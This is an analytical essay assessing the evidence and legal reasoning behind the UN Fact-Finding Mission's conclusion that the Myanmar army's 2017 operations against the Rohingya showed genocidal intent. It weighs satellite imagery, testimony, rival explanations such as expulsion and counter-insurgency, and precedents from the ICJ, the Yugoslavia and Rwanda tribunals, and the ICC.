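| Conclusion | Evidence at Kyauk Pan Du | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fire destroyed most of the houses | Satellite image of 1 December 2017 | The image does not give the exact date |
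| The fires hit Rohingya homes and missed others | The model village, with its pagoda, is intact | Analysts inferred ethnicity from layout and buildings |
| Soldiers and Rakhine men lit the fires | Testimony from a resident | The images cannot confirm who they were |
| Soldiers directed the burning | The same resident said they told Rakhine men which houses to burn | This detail comes from one account |
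| The authorities did not want the residents back | Clearance in two hamlets from November 2017 | The government said it was preparing for returns |

The images show what was damaged, where, and within what range of dates. Testimony identifies the perpetrators and describes how they acted. Investigators need both to draw any conclusion about purpose, because they have to know who burned the houses before asking why, and how widespread the burning was before treating it as more than one unit's conduct.

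Investigators can also check images and testimony against each other. UNOSAT's analysts could find burned villages without refugees' help, so a match is good evidence that a witness was right about the fire, but weaker evidence for the rest of the account. At Zaw Ma Tet, one man said that soldiers had burned the market and then demanded 60 million kyat, Myanmar's currency, to spare the village. The residents could not pay and fled. Images show that the village later burned, but they cannot show whether soldiers demanded money.

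The mission combined interviews and satellite images most effectively at places such as Sin Oe Pyin in Buthidaung. Several interviewees said that soldiers had entered the village around 26 August, shot at people and set houses on fire. The images confirm that the village had burned by 16 September, and neither the government nor anyone else had reported an ARSA attack nearby. Together these facts make it very likely that soldiers deliberately burned a civilian village where they had no battle to fight.

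### Did residents burn their own homes?

The military said that Rohingya militants and villagers had set fire to their own houses. The authorities had made a similar claim in 2016. Human Rights Watch (2016) counted 1,500 destroyed buildings in Maungdaw that year and used satellite images and eyewitness accounts to dispute the claim. According to the Myanmar news outlet Mizzima, Human Rights Watch said the government had offered no evidence for the claim in either year.

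Selective burning, the most striking pattern in the images, does not help to refute this claim. If Rohingya had burned their own homes, the images would also show destroyed Rohingya villages next to intact Rakhine ones. The timing is better evidence against it, because the burning continued for months after most Rohingya had fled. The bulldozing also shows that the authorities were willing to destroy Rohingya houses that were still standing.

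The strongest evidence against the claim is testimony. Refugees from many villages described soldiers firing "launchers" that set buildings alight with a loud explosion. The mission thought these were probably rocket-propelled grenade launchers or recoilless rifles, which the Tatmadaw uses. ARSA had little that could do this. The government reported seizing 15 assorted firearms and 67 homemade explosive devices from the group.

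The mission noticed that Rohingya refugees were widely reluctant to talk about ARSA, which weakens this testimony, because they might not have said so if ARSA had burned some Rohingya houses. The mission did hold ARSA responsible for arson at Ah Htet Pyu Ma and took seriously the allegation about the Mro homes near Min Gyi, but it found no indication that ARSA had burned Rohingya villages.

The claim might be true of Ah Htet Pyu Ma, where the half that was probably Rohingya also burned and the mission did not establish who was responsible for that part. But for the claim to explain most of the 392 damaged settlements, Rohingya across three townships would have had to destroy their own shelter and food during the monsoon, then give consistent false accounts of soldiers doing it.

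## From patterns of conduct to genocidal intent

The interviews and satellite images gave the mission good evidence that soldiers had killed, raped and burned across three townships. To call this genocide, the mission had to show that the conduct fell within the Genocide Convention's list of acts, which was the easier part, and that the people behind it intended to destroy the Rohingya.

### Four of the five acts

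The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar needed little argument to establish that killings had occurred. In its detailed findings, it put the deaths from the 2017 operations at more than 10,000, a firmer figure than the "up to 10,000" in its main report. The difference has no legal effect because the Genocide Convention sets no minimum number of deaths.

Serious bodily or mental harm need not be permanent, but it has to go well beyond temporary distress and be grave enough to threaten the group's destruction. The mission counted the rapes and the survivors' bullet, knife and burn wounds as serious bodily harm. Soldiers had bitten so many women and girls that the mission found it hard to see the bites as anything but a deliberate kind of branding. Its evidence of mental harm included an expert opinion and reports of self-injury and attempted suicide in the camps. It also drew a parallel with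 Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the women, children and elderly people those forces separated from their relatives and drove out had suffered serious mental harm.

Imposing destructive conditions of life covers what lawyers call slow death. The mission cited years of restrictions on movement, food, medical care and humanitarian aid, and the acute malnutrition that followed. It also cited the expulsions, the razed villages, the rapes and the hardship of the camps in Bangladesh. This reading is broad because, although blocking aid can starve people, Myanmar did not run the camps, and their overcrowding is a result of expulsion more than a method of killing. The Lowy Institute pointed out before the 2026 judgment that the Court had considered this category in earlier cases but had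 never made a finding under it.

The finding on births had two parts. For years, local orders in northern Rakhine had required Rohingya to get permission to marry and had limited the number and spacing of their children. Couples waited a long time for permission, some risked punishment by marrying only in a religious ceremony, and some women had unsafe abortions. Officials justified such rules by citing "uncontrollable" Rohingya birth rates, although the 2014 census showed that the Muslim share of Myanmar's population had not risen meaningfully in recent decades.

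The other part was rape. Most victims were of childbearing age or younger, and attackers often mutilated their genitals. Stigma also made survivors less likely to marry, and some husbands rejected their wives. The mission cited a judgment of the UN tribunal for Rwanda that rape can be a measure to prevent births if the victim afterwards refuses to have children. But it wrote only that the rapes "may have been aimed at" reproduction, which is weak support for a finding. The mutilation and the marriage orders are better evidence than the victims' ages, which add little because soldiers who weren't trying to prevent births might also choose young women.

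The findings on conditions of life and on preventing births already include a judgment about purpose, because the conditions must be "calculated" to destroy the group and the measures must be "intended" to prevent births. Anyone who doubts the mission's reasoning about purpose should doubt these two findings too. The case for genocide does not depend on them, because killing with the required intent is enough.

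### Learning from earlier judgments

The mission identified the kinds of evidence from which judges at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia had inferred genocidal intent, and checked whether the same kinds existed in Rakhine State. It cited a dissenting opinion by Anita Ušacka, a judge of the International Criminal Court, for the list of relevant factors. It then weighed all the evidence together, as the two tribunals require.

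The mission concluded that "the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present", and left it to prosecutors and courts to decide whether any particular person had that intent. This conclusion was narrower than most news reports suggested.

The weakness of this method is that the same factors can be present where judges found no genocide. In Bosnia, international judges inferred genocidal intent at Srebrenica but not from the 1992 campaign of killing, detention and expulsion in other municipalities, which also involved nationalist rhetoric, organised attacks and a wish to change who lived there. Resemblance to past genocides therefore supports the inference only to the extent that a case resembles them more closely than it resembles campaigns like the one in 1992.

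The mission grouped its evidence into five sets of indicators.

### Oppression and hate speech

Hostility to the Rohingya was official as well as popular. In November 2012 the Rakhine Nationalities Development Party cited Hitler in its own publication to argue that "inhuman acts" were sometimes necessary to "maintain a race". The immigration ministry's motto was that the earth does not swallow a race, but another race will. Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, repeated the idea on Facebook on 21 September 2017 and claimed that the "Bengali population exploded" and that these "aliens" had tried to seize land. In 2018 the Tatmadaw's public relations department published a book on the crisis that used photographs from Tanzania and Bangladesh as proof of "Bengalis" entering Rakhine State.

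Facebook carried much of this. Myanmar had about one mobile subscription for every 100 people in 2010 and almost 96 by 2016, and mobile networks offered cheap or free access to Facebook. By 2018 Facebook had around 20 million active users in the country, and for most of them it was the whole internet. The office of Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, used a Facebook banner reading "fake rape" to dismiss the allegations of sexual violence. The mission could not establish how far such posts had caused violence, and Facebook said it could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

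On its own, this evidence shows contempt and fear, which many minorities endure without anyone trying to destroy them, and calling people illegal immigrants suggests a wish to deport them. But the rhetoric is relevant to the words "as such" in the Convention's definition, since it makes it much more likely that soldiers attacked villagers because they were Rohingya. It also helps explain why the army treated a whole population as the enemy after an attack by a small armed group.

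### What commanders and soldiers said

Statements of purpose can be the best evidence of intent if the speaker had some control over the violence. Many of the most extreme speakers had none. Nay Myo Wai, who chaired the Peace and Diversity Party, told a cheering crowd in Yangon in 2015 to shoot, kill and bury the Rohingya, but he commanded no troops.

Some of the evidence came from what the attackers themselves said and wrote. A police officer involved in the operations wrote on Facebook, "Have been wanting to kill these 'Kalar' for so long", using a slur for Muslims. A soldier wrote that he was excited to be going to Rakhine State because "Muslim dogs" threatened the country. Refugees remembered attackers shouting "we will kill you all", but also "go away" and "you don't belong here". The mission compared these remarks with those of attackers in Rwanda, whose songs about exterminating the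 Tutsi had helped judges find genocidal intent. The police officer's post and the threats to kill everyone are comparable to those songs, but the demands to leave are not.

The most incriminating statement by an officer in the field came before the ARSA attacks. On 22 August 2017, leaders of the 33rd Light Infantry Division met Rohingya elders at a school in Chut Pyin. The authorities wanted Rohingya to accept the National Verification Card, an identity document that most refused because they thought it would confirm them as immigrants. A commander told the elders to accept the card or be killed, as villagers in northern Myanmar had been. The elders refused, and one of the worst massacres soon took place in Chut Pyin. The mission had the commander's name and several sources for the threat. But he had offered the elders a way to survive, so he may have meant to force the Rohingya to submit,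 and to kill them only if they resisted.

Min Aung Hlaing made his best-known remark on Facebook on 2 September 2017, at the height of the operations. (The mission's main report misprints the year as 2018.) He wrote that earlier governments had failed to solve the "Bengali problem", that it was now "an unfinished job", and that the current government was handling it with great care. He traced the problem to 1942, when the Rohingya supported the British, the Rakhine supported the Japanese, and the two communities fought each other.

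The mission inferred that the army was pursuing something larger than the defeat of ARSA. This is reasonable, because ARSA did not exist in 1942. But the main report of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar also attributes to him a statement that the operations "were not a response to a concrete threat from ARSA". The words it quotes from the post contain no such denial. He also did not explain what finishing the job would involve. It could have meant killing the Rohingya, expelling them or controlling them more tightly.

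His later posts fit an intent to expel better. On 11 October he wrote that "the native place of Bengali is really Bengal" and suggested that people had fled there because they expected to be safer. By then he was defending the army against foreign criticism, so these posts are weak evidence of what he had wanted in August.

The clearest statements of a wish to kill Rohingya therefore came from people with little or no authority over the operations, while the man with the most authority spoke vaguely. The commander at Chut Pyin comes closest to combining authority with a clear statement. Taken with the other evidence, the statements make it harder to believe that soldiers saw villagers only as people caught up in a battle with ARSA.

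### Policies to change the population

Myanmar's authorities had tried for decades to reduce the Rohingya share of the population in Rakhine State. They restricted marriages and births among the Rohingya, denied most of them nationality and, from the 1990s, took land to build "model villages" for Buddhist settlers. After the 2017 exodus, they planned houses for other groups where Rohingya villages had stood.

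These policies show a lasting official aim, which hate speech cannot show. But a government can drive people out without wanting to kill them, and the mission admitted that wanting fewer members of a group in an area is not the same as wanting to destroy the group.

To connect the two aims, the mission relied on a 1996 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal about Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader. The judges had considered a plan for an ethnically homogeneous state, the use of violence to exclude others, and the targeted group's lack of a claim to any specific territory. They found that these supported an inference that the plan included destroying the group. The Rohingya were in a similar position because they had no other recognised homeland. But the decision is a weak basis for inferring a plan of destruction from a policy of exclusion. The judges made it when reviewing the indictment,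 long before the trial, and in 2016 the same tribunal convicted Karadžić of genocide at Srebrenica but acquitted him of genocide in the other municipalities.

The policies still strengthen the wider case because they suggest a state motive that existed long before ARSA and link the army's conduct to government decisions. An aim to change the population is also compatible with genocidal intent, because destroying a group can serve a broader goal, as a contributor to Just Security's *Gambia v. Myanmar* collection argued. But the policies cannot show that officials had moved from wanting the Rohingya gone to wanting them destroyed.

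### Preparation and organisation

The army was ready before ARSA attacked. On 9 August 2017 politicians from the Arakan National Party, which represents ethnic Rakhine, met Min Aung Hlaing and asked for more security. The next day the Tatmadaw flew more than 1,600 soldiers of the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions into Rakhine State. As many as nine other battalions joined the command responsible for Buthidaung, along with an armoured brigade of up to 60 tanks and personnel carriers. Eight transport helicopters also arrived. A shopkeeper beside a military camp watched soldiers unload "launchers" from white sacks about four days before they attacked his village.

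Meanwhile, the authorities were disarming the Rohingya and arming the Rakhine. They made Rohingya families remove the fences around their homes and confiscated their knives, even those for cleaning fish. A deputy minister later told parliament that 34 new Rakhine militia groups had formed in the area after October 2016, and that the Tatmadaw had armed and trained three of them.

In one Maungdaw village tract, up to ten Hindu families left at short notice a day or two before 25 August. The mission thought that these departures, and the warnings some Rakhine gave their Rohingya neighbours, might mean that other communities knew what was coming. Two of the neighbours who gave warnings, neither of whom is known to have seen an order, differed on the point in dispute. One said the government was "planning to drive away your people", and the other said that soldiers were coming "to kill every Muslim".

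The preparations make it very unlikely that the operations were spontaneous. Moving that many men and vehicles required decisions at the top of the army, and the attacks then followed much the same sequence across three townships for weeks. When it described the build-up, the mission concluded only that the Tatmadaw had planned the operations "or at least the ability" to carry them out on a large scale. But in its analysis of intent, the mission treated this finding as evidence of a plan of destruction.

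The build-up does not support that step without other evidence. ARSA was preparing to attack, and an army expecting an attack might also have brought in troops and confiscated knives. Doctrine could explain the similar methods used across many villages. Since the 1960s the Tatmadaw has used a strategy called "Four Cuts" to cut insurgents off from food, money, intelligence and recruits, often by burning villages and killing civilians. The mission documented such campaigns against other minorities in northern Myanmar and called them crimes against humanity, not genocide.

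The mission also saw evidence of planning in the choice of victims. It wrote that attackers had singled out women of reproductive age, children, and educated or influential men. The killing of community leaders matters because judges consider the prominence of victims when deciding whether an attacker targeted a substantial part of a group. But the mission also wrote that "everyone was a target and no one was spared". The more indiscriminate the attacks were, the harder it is to show that soldiers selected particular kinds of people.

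Evidence of organisation is most useful when combined with evidence of brutality. If soldiers had acted on their own, their cruelty would reveal little about their commanders. Because the army planned and coordinated the operations, the repeated massacres and rapes are evidence of what senior officers ordered, or at least were willing to accept.

### Scale and brutality

Attackers killed infants, raped pregnant women and burned people who were too old or disabled to run. Judges at the Rwanda tribunal had treated a brutal attack on several thousand members of an ethnic group as a sign of genocidal intent in itself. They had also held that attackers who did not spare pregnant women and babies meant to wipe out the whole group.

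This evidence bears most directly on intent to destroy the group, because soldiers killed people who posed no threat. Killing captives and babies does not help secure a village or suppress an insurgency. But cruelty can serve to terrify survivors into leaving. The claim that nobody was spared is also too strong, because the mission had heard from refugees whom soldiers surrounded and then released on condition that they never return.

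A comparison published a year later strengthened the evidence about rape. In 2019 the Tatmadaw was fighting the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force, in the same state. According to the UN Human Rights Council's summary of the 2019 findings, the mission found no widespread mass sexual violence against Rakhine women in that conflict and concluded that the highest commanders appeared able to control whether their troops raped civilians. Because the army and the region were the same, the comparison makes it harder to blame the rapes of 2017 on poor discipline. It suggests that commanders allowed or wanted them, although their purpose could still have been terror rather than genocide.

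At the end of its analysis, the mission asked what the authorities would have done if they had wanted to destroy the Rohingya, and found that the authorities' actions "read as a veritable check-list". This shows that the evidence fits genocide. To show that it fits genocide better than any other explanation, the mission also had to ask what the authorities would have done if they had only wanted to expel the Rohingya.

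The number of indicators can also make the case look stronger than it is. Hate speech, exclusionary laws and soldiers' insults all stem from long-standing hostility to the Rohingya, so they overlap as evidence. The troop movements and the killing of captives add evidence that the hostility alone does not provide.

### Whose intent?

The mission wrote that it could not find genocide "in the abstract", because the crime depends on whether a particular perpetrator, or group of perpetrators, intended to destroy the protected group. It then declined to make that finding about any individual. It wrote only that the words of soldiers and police "may demonstrate" such an intent.

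For the generals, it went no further than calling for investigation and prosecution. The six it named as priorities were:

- Senior-General Min Aung Hlaing, commander-in-chief, who could order any unit into combat
- Vice Senior-General Soe Win, his deputy, to whom the 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions reported directly
- Lieutenant-General Aung Kyaw Zaw, commander of the Bureau of Special Operations-3
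- Major-General Maung Maung Soe, head of the Western Command, whose units took part in the operations
- Brigadier-General Aung Aung, commander of the 33rd Light Infantry Division
- Brigadier-General Than Oo, commander of the 99th Light Infantry Division

The argument against these men rested mainly on their control of the troops. The mission thought such consistent tactics were possible only under a single command. The commanders knew of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. That can make a commander criminally liable, but it does not prove that he wanted the Rohingya destroyed, because he may have ignored the crimes out of indifference.

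The Tatmadaw's inspector-general investigated the operations and reported that all security personnel had "abided by the orders and directions of superior bodies", which made it harder for the generals to blame their men. The mission replied that, in that case, those superior bodies were responsible for the crimes. This is a fair answer to any claim that soldiers disobeyed orders. But the inspector-general also denied that security personnel had used excessive force, so his report is not evidence that anyone ordered massacres.

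Attributing the conduct to the state is simpler, because the army is one of its organs. A state can also be responsible for civilians who act under its direction. The mission found no indication that Myanmar's civilian leaders had planned the operations, though it criticised them for spreading false accounts and overseeing the destruction of evidence. Even if they had no part in the planning, the state is still responsible for what the army did.

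Attributing intent to a state is harder, because a state has no mind. An investigator can identify officials whose intent counts as the state's, or can infer a common purpose from the state's policies and the conduct of its forces as a whole. In 2018 the mission collected evidence that could support either approach, but some of it concerned monks, party politicians and anonymous soldiers, whose intent does not automatically count as the state's.

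### The 2019 findings

A year later, the mission dropped much of its caution about the state. Its 2019 report affirmed that Myanmar bore state responsibility under the prohibition of genocide and stated that the operations reflected "a well-developed and State-endorsed policy" towards the Rohingya. The mission also compiled a confidential list of more than 100 people suspected of international crimes in Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States, including civilian officials and members of armed groups.

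The mission also returned to the threats over the identity cards. Officials had summoned people as representatives of Rohingya villages, not as individuals, and the mission took this to show that they were threatening the Rohingya "as such". That inference is right, but it proves only part of genocidal intent. Officials can threaten people because of their ethnicity and still aim only to make them accept a document. The mission nevertheless described the threats as indicating genocidal intent.

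In its more detailed 2019 findings, the mission concluded that the evidence of the state's genocidal intent had strengthened, and that there was a "serious risk" of further genocidal acts. Rohingya Khobor, a Rohingya news outlet, reproduced the passage, which lists these considerations:

- the government's continued denial of Rohingya citizenship and ethnic identity
- the living conditions it imposed on them
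- its failure to reform the laws that subjugated them
- continuing hate speech
- its "prior commission of genocide"
- its disregard for accountability for the operations of 2016 and 2017

The list is persuasive as evidence of future risk. About 600,000 Rohingya remained in Rakhine State, under the same army and the same restrictions. In the previous year, the mission had recorded nothing as grave as the 2017 attacks, but the conditions that had preceded those attacks were still there.

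The list is weaker evidence of what the state intended in 2017. A government may refuse reforms and protect its soldiers because it approved of genocide, or because it fears the army and wants to avoid blame. Including "prior commission of genocide" is circular if the aim is to show genocidal intent, because genocide requires that intent by definition. In 2018 the mission had found only that the factors allowing such an inference were present, but a year later it treated the genocide itself as one of the facts.

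The Gambia went to the Court two months after these findings. In its application (ICJ, 2019), it said that several UN investigations had underscored the genocidal intent of the crimes, and it stated as fact that the acts "were intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group". It dropped the mission's more cautious wording of 2018, and it now had to prove the claim to a much higher standard.

### Destroying people or destroying a community

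The mission accepted that "destroy" means physical or biological destruction, but it did not always keep to this rule in its own reasoning.

The clearest lapse is in the mission's treatment of rape. It concluded that the sexual violence was partly an effort to "weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya community" and contribute to "the breakdown of the Rohingya way of life". It also wrote that the rapes aimed to destroy "the very fabric of the community", and it described the demolition of villages as the physical destruction of Rohingya life "as it once was". But a community can lose its villages, customs and social ties while its members survive. Even in 2019, the mission described the government's continuing attack as "aimed at erasing the identity" of the Rohingya and removing them from Myanmar, which sounds more like cultural destruction and expulsion.

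Myanmar noticed this early. In 2019 its lawyers stressed the difference between physical and cultural genocide and pointed to the passage about demolished villages, according to Zsuzsanna Deen-Racsmány's *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026). At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia also spoke of the Rohingya's "social fabric" and way of life, but both sides accepted that genocide requires intent to destroy a group physically or biologically.

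Deen-Racsmány, an independent legal scholar, argued before the judgment that the Court should reconsider this rule. The Convention says only "destroy", without "physically". The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the narrower meaning largely from the treaty's drafting history, and the Court followed it in the cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought against Serbia. Criminal judges have a reason to read definitions narrowly, because nobody should go to prison for conduct the law did not clearly prohibit. That reason does not apply when a court decides whether a state is responsible, and the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties give drafting history a secondary role. Some judges in earlier cases had also favoured a broader meaning.

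This is a serious argument, but accepting it would mean that the same treaty sentence had different meanings for a general and his government. It would also make genocide harder to distinguish from forced assimilation. In any case, the mission did not adopt the broader definition, so its reasoning has to hold under the narrow one.

Some of the evidence about the community can be read that way. The mission cited a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment, *Blagojević and Jokić*, which held that forcible transfer may lead to a group's physical destruction if the group can no longer reconstitute itself. Rape can contribute to biological destruction if it prevents births, whether through injury or because survivors do not marry. Demolishing homes can also support an inference of physical destruction when the same forces are killing the inhabitants. In each case, the investigator must still show that the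 perpetrators wanted the group's physical or biological destruction, not only that the community broke up.

Without the passages on social cohesion and way of life, the mission's case still has its strongest evidence: the killing of captives and infants, the burning of people inside locked houses, and the planning behind the operations. But it loses much of the support it drew from demolished villages, resettlement and stigma, which are all easier to explain by a wish to remove the Rohingya from Myanmar permanently.

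## Rival explanations and the test of the only reasonable inference

The test of the only reasonable inference determines whether a wish to remove the Rohingya defeats the case for genocide. The test came out of cases about the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia each brought a genocide claim to the Court over those wars. Croatia's and Serbia's claims failed entirely, and Bosnia proved genocide only at Srebrenica.

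### How the Court developed the test

Bosnia argued that Serb forces had treated Muslims so similarly across the country, especially in detention camps, that there must have been a plan to destroy them. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected "such a broad proposition". A claimant could prove a general plan, or show genocidal intent convincingly from particular circumstances. If it relied on a pattern of conduct, that pattern had to be such that it "could only point to the existence of such intent".

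The main rival explanation in Bosnia was expulsion. In May 1992 the Bosnian Serb leadership adopted six strategic goals, the first being separation from the other two ethnic communities. Bosnia also cited a 1994 speech in which Radovan Karadžić, according to its translation, spoke of driving Croats and Muslims from their homes by war. The Court called the statement shocking but did not accept it as proof of an intent to destroy, because Serb leaders could have created a larger Serb state by expelling people. It also noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal had convicted people on genocide charges only over Srebrenica. That was relevant, but the Court also counted charges that prosecutors had withdrawn in plea agreements, which are weaker evidence because a prosecutor may drop a well-founded charge to secure a guilty plea.

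Expulsion does not explain Srebrenica nearly as well, because Bosnian Serb forces killed the men and boys although they could have driven them out with their families. The Court accepted that this was genocide. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it, as Opinio Juris noted.

Croatia later complained that the 2007 wording was too restrictive and asked the Court to adopt the Yugoslavia tribunal's version, under which genocidal intent must be the only *reasonable* inference. In *Application of Genocide Convention (Judgment)* (2015), usually known as *Croatia v. Serbia*, the Court replied that the two versions meant the same thing. It said reasonableness was implicit in the 2007 wording, because otherwise nobody could prove intent by inference. Judges can therefore infer genocidal intent even if other explanations are conceivable, as long as none of them is reasonable.

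Croatia did prove a pattern. From August 1991, the Yugoslav army and Serb forces attacked Croat towns and villages in a broadly similar way, killing and injuring residents and expelling others. The Court agreed that the killings and injuries were among the acts listed in the Genocide Convention, but found that other aims could reasonably explain them:

- Serb leaders wanted an ethnically homogeneous state, and the violence frightened Croats into leaving. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people fled one Serb-held region in a year.
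- At Vukovar, a city that Serb forces besieged, the attackers were punishing the population as an example to others. They also evacuated many civilians and spared some captured fighters.
- At nearby Ovčara, the attackers ill-treated prisoners because they saw them as enemy soldiers.

Croatia also argued that Serb forces had killed Croats whenever they had the opportunity. The Court answered that even Croatia's figure of 12,500 deaths, which Serbia disputed, was small compared with the size of the targeted part of the group. Serbia's counter-claim concerned Operation Storm, a Croatian offensive against Serb-held territory in 1995. According to the judgment's headnote, it failed too, because the acts were not on a scale that could only reasonably point to genocidal intent.

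The Croatian case is a precedent that makes genocide in Rakhine State harder to prove. In both places, attackers followed a similar sequence in one village after another, and most of the population fled. Croatia claimed a higher death toll than the mission's estimate of 10,000. But the deaths in Rakhine occurred within weeks rather than years, and many of the victims were infants or captive villagers whom soldiers had little reason to see as enemy fighters.

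A rival explanation can also be true without defeating the claim, because an army may want both to expel a group and to destroy a substantial part of it. As Klamberg (2026) put it in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it need not be the only intent. The judges who disagreed about Myanmar in 2026 all accepted this distinction. Myanmar's army plainly wanted the Rohingya gone, so the question is whether that wish alone could reasonably explain everything the soldiers did.

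Before the 2026 judgment, Opinio Juris argued that the test favours accused states because they can almost always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism, loss of control or mixed motives. This is a real danger if judges accept any coherent explanation as reasonable, but a much smaller one if they require the explanation to fit the worst of the established facts.

### Does a lower standard of proof change the test?

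The mission needed only reasonable grounds for its conclusions, so it is unclear whether it had to eliminate rival explanations or only to show that genocide was a reasonable one. Suppose an investigator decides that an intent to destroy and an intent to expel could both reasonably explain the same attacks. The Court would have to reject the claim of genocide. But a prudent person could still reasonably conclude that genocide had occurred, and "reasonable grounds" seems to require no more than that.

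Judge Keith's separate opinion in the Croatian case offers some support for the looser reading. He pointed out that the Court had set its test while also requiring fully conclusive evidence. A body with a lower standard of proof has less reason to adopt the same test.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, had to answer this question in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. In July 2008 its prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for him over attacks on the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples in Darfur. ICC judges can issue a warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime. The prosecutor had no direct proof of genocidal intent and relied entirely on inference.

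In March 2009 the pre-trial judges issued a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity. A majority refused to include genocide because they considered genocidal intent only one of several reasonable conclusions. Even if Sudan's government had tried to conceal its crimes, for example, it might have been hiding war crimes rather than genocide. The majority also thought that official statements showed an intent to persecute the three groups but not to destroy them. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented because she thought it was enough for genocidal intent to be one reasonable conclusion, and that the evidence met this test.

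The Appeals Chamber unanimously reversed the refusal in *The Prosecutor v. Omar Hassan Ahmad Al Bashir* (2010). It reasoned as follows:

1. The ICC's statute sets three rising thresholds: reasonable grounds to believe for an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to believe for confirming the charges, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction.
2. If genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion, no reasonable doubt about it remains. A judge who requires this is therefore requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.
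3. Judges may not demand that much at the arrest stage, because the prosecutor can still gather more evidence before the trial.

The Appeals Chamber drew on European human rights law, under which police may arrest someone if the facts would satisfy an objective observer that the person "may have committed the offence". It sent the matter back to the pre-trial judges to decide whether the evidence against al-Bashir met the lower threshold, and they found that it did (International Criminal Court, 2010). The choice of test therefore determined whether al-Bashir would face a genocide charge.

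This ruling governs only ICC arrest warrants, but its logic applies well to a body whose purpose is to start an investigation. Its second step is weaker outside a courtroom because it assumes that the facts are certain. Suppose investigators have reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers killed every captive in a village, including people trying to leave. If that happened, an intent to destroy might be the only reasonable inference. But the investigators could still have some doubt that it happened, so their conclusion would fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

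A fact-finding body can therefore apply a lower standard to the facts and the strict test to the inference without contradiction. If it does, it makes a much stronger claim than a body that shows only that genocide is one reasonable reading of the evidence. Both might describe their conclusions as findings on reasonable grounds, so readers need to know which test each body used.

### How the mission answered the rival explanations

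The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar devoted only five paragraphs of its detailed findings to other possible explanations of the army's intent. It had already considered whether the violence was spontaneous when it discussed how well the army had organised the attacks.

| Rival explanation | The mission's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate operations against ARSA | ARSA was small, and the army could have used far more limited means | Unlawful counter-insurgency against the whole population |
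| Changing the ethnic make-up of Rakhine State | The authorities had pursued this for years without mass violence | A switch to violent methods in 2017 |
| Expulsion without destruction | The scale, the brutality and the demolition of villages make this hard to accept | Killing to frighten people out, and demolition to keep them out |
| Spontaneous or uncoordinated violence | The attacks were too similar and too well organised | Very little |

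The mission first set out the official explanation, which was that the army was removing a terrorist threat and making the area easier to control. The government would build new villages near security posts, screen returning refugees for terrorists and make them accept identity cards. The mission replied that this explained the operations only if every Rohingya was a terrorist. The army knew the region and knew that ARSA posed a limited threat. The mission saw "an alternative intent" in the gang rapes, the killing of babies and the erasure of villages, and in the commander-in-chief's references to a "Bengali problem" dating from 1942.

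This refutes the claim that the operations were legitimate, but it does not rule out a brutal and illegal counter-insurgency campaign in which the army treated all Rohingya as the enemy, like the "Four Cuts" campaigns in Kachin and Shan States. The mission found that in those campaigns the Tatmadaw assumed that everyone of a given ethnicity supported the associated armed group.

The mission heard similar language in the north, where a witness to a gang rape recalled soldiers threatening to torture Kachin women "until you are extinct". It treated such language as evidence of discrimination, but in Rakhine State it treated soldiers' threats to kill the Rohingya as possible evidence of genocidal intent. The violence in Rakhine was far more concentrated, which may justify the difference. But the mission needed to explain why a doctrine that accounted for atrocities in the north could not also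 account for those in Rakhine.

The mission's answer on demographic change has a similar gap. It considered whether the authorities "may have been legitimately seeking demographic change", and replied that this would not have required mass killing, systematic rape, mass deportation and the destruction of villages. The killings and rapes need a further explanation, but deporting people and burning their homes is the most direct way to change a region's population. The authorities' earlier use of non-violent methods shows only that they had not previously gone so far.

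Expulsion was the strongest rival explanation, and the mission answered it in three sentences. It said that the expulsion argument "falls at the same hurdle", and pointed to the scale and brutality of the violence, the demolition of villages and decades of oppression. But the demolition of villages fits expulsion at least as well as genocide. The Court accepted in 2015 that Serb forces had used killing and destruction to frighten Croats into leaving, and the mission did not address this.

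The mission had better evidence than it used here. Soldiers fired on boats already heading for Bangladesh, killed men they had tied up and burned people inside locked houses. An army that only wanted people to leave would have had little reason to kill those who were leaving or to stop others from getting out. But some soldiers let whole groups go. The mission should have weighed these facts against each other, because general statements about brutality cannot show whether soldiers were killing to drive people out or to destroy them.

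It also left out collective punishment, which the Court had accepted as an explanation for Vukovar. Revenge for ARSA's attacks could explain much of the cruelty and the choice of civilian victims. It doesn't explain as well the military build-up before ARSA attacked, or the burning and bulldozing that continued for months afterwards.

### Which test the mission applied

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar wrote that to establish genocidal intent beyond reasonable doubt from circumstantial evidence, it must be the only reasonable inference. The mission did not claim to meet this criminal standard, but it still looked for other reasonable inferences. It would not have needed to do so if one reasonable explanation among several was enough.

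The mission's conclusions vary in strength. In the main report, it discounted the other inferences as unreasonable, as the strict test requires. In the detailed findings, it said only that the evidence makes it "difficult to consider any such inferences as reasonable", and concluded that the factors "allowing" an inference of genocidal intent are present. The mission asked the strict test's question, but its answer in the detailed findings fits the looser test better.

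That analysis easily meets the looser test. A prudent person who read the evidence of massacres, planning and official hostility could reasonably conclude that those responsible wanted to destroy the Rohingya. The analysis does not meet the strict test, because it leaves the most plausible versions of the counter-insurgency and expulsion explanations largely unanswered. The flaw is in the mission's reasoning, and its evidence might support a better argument.

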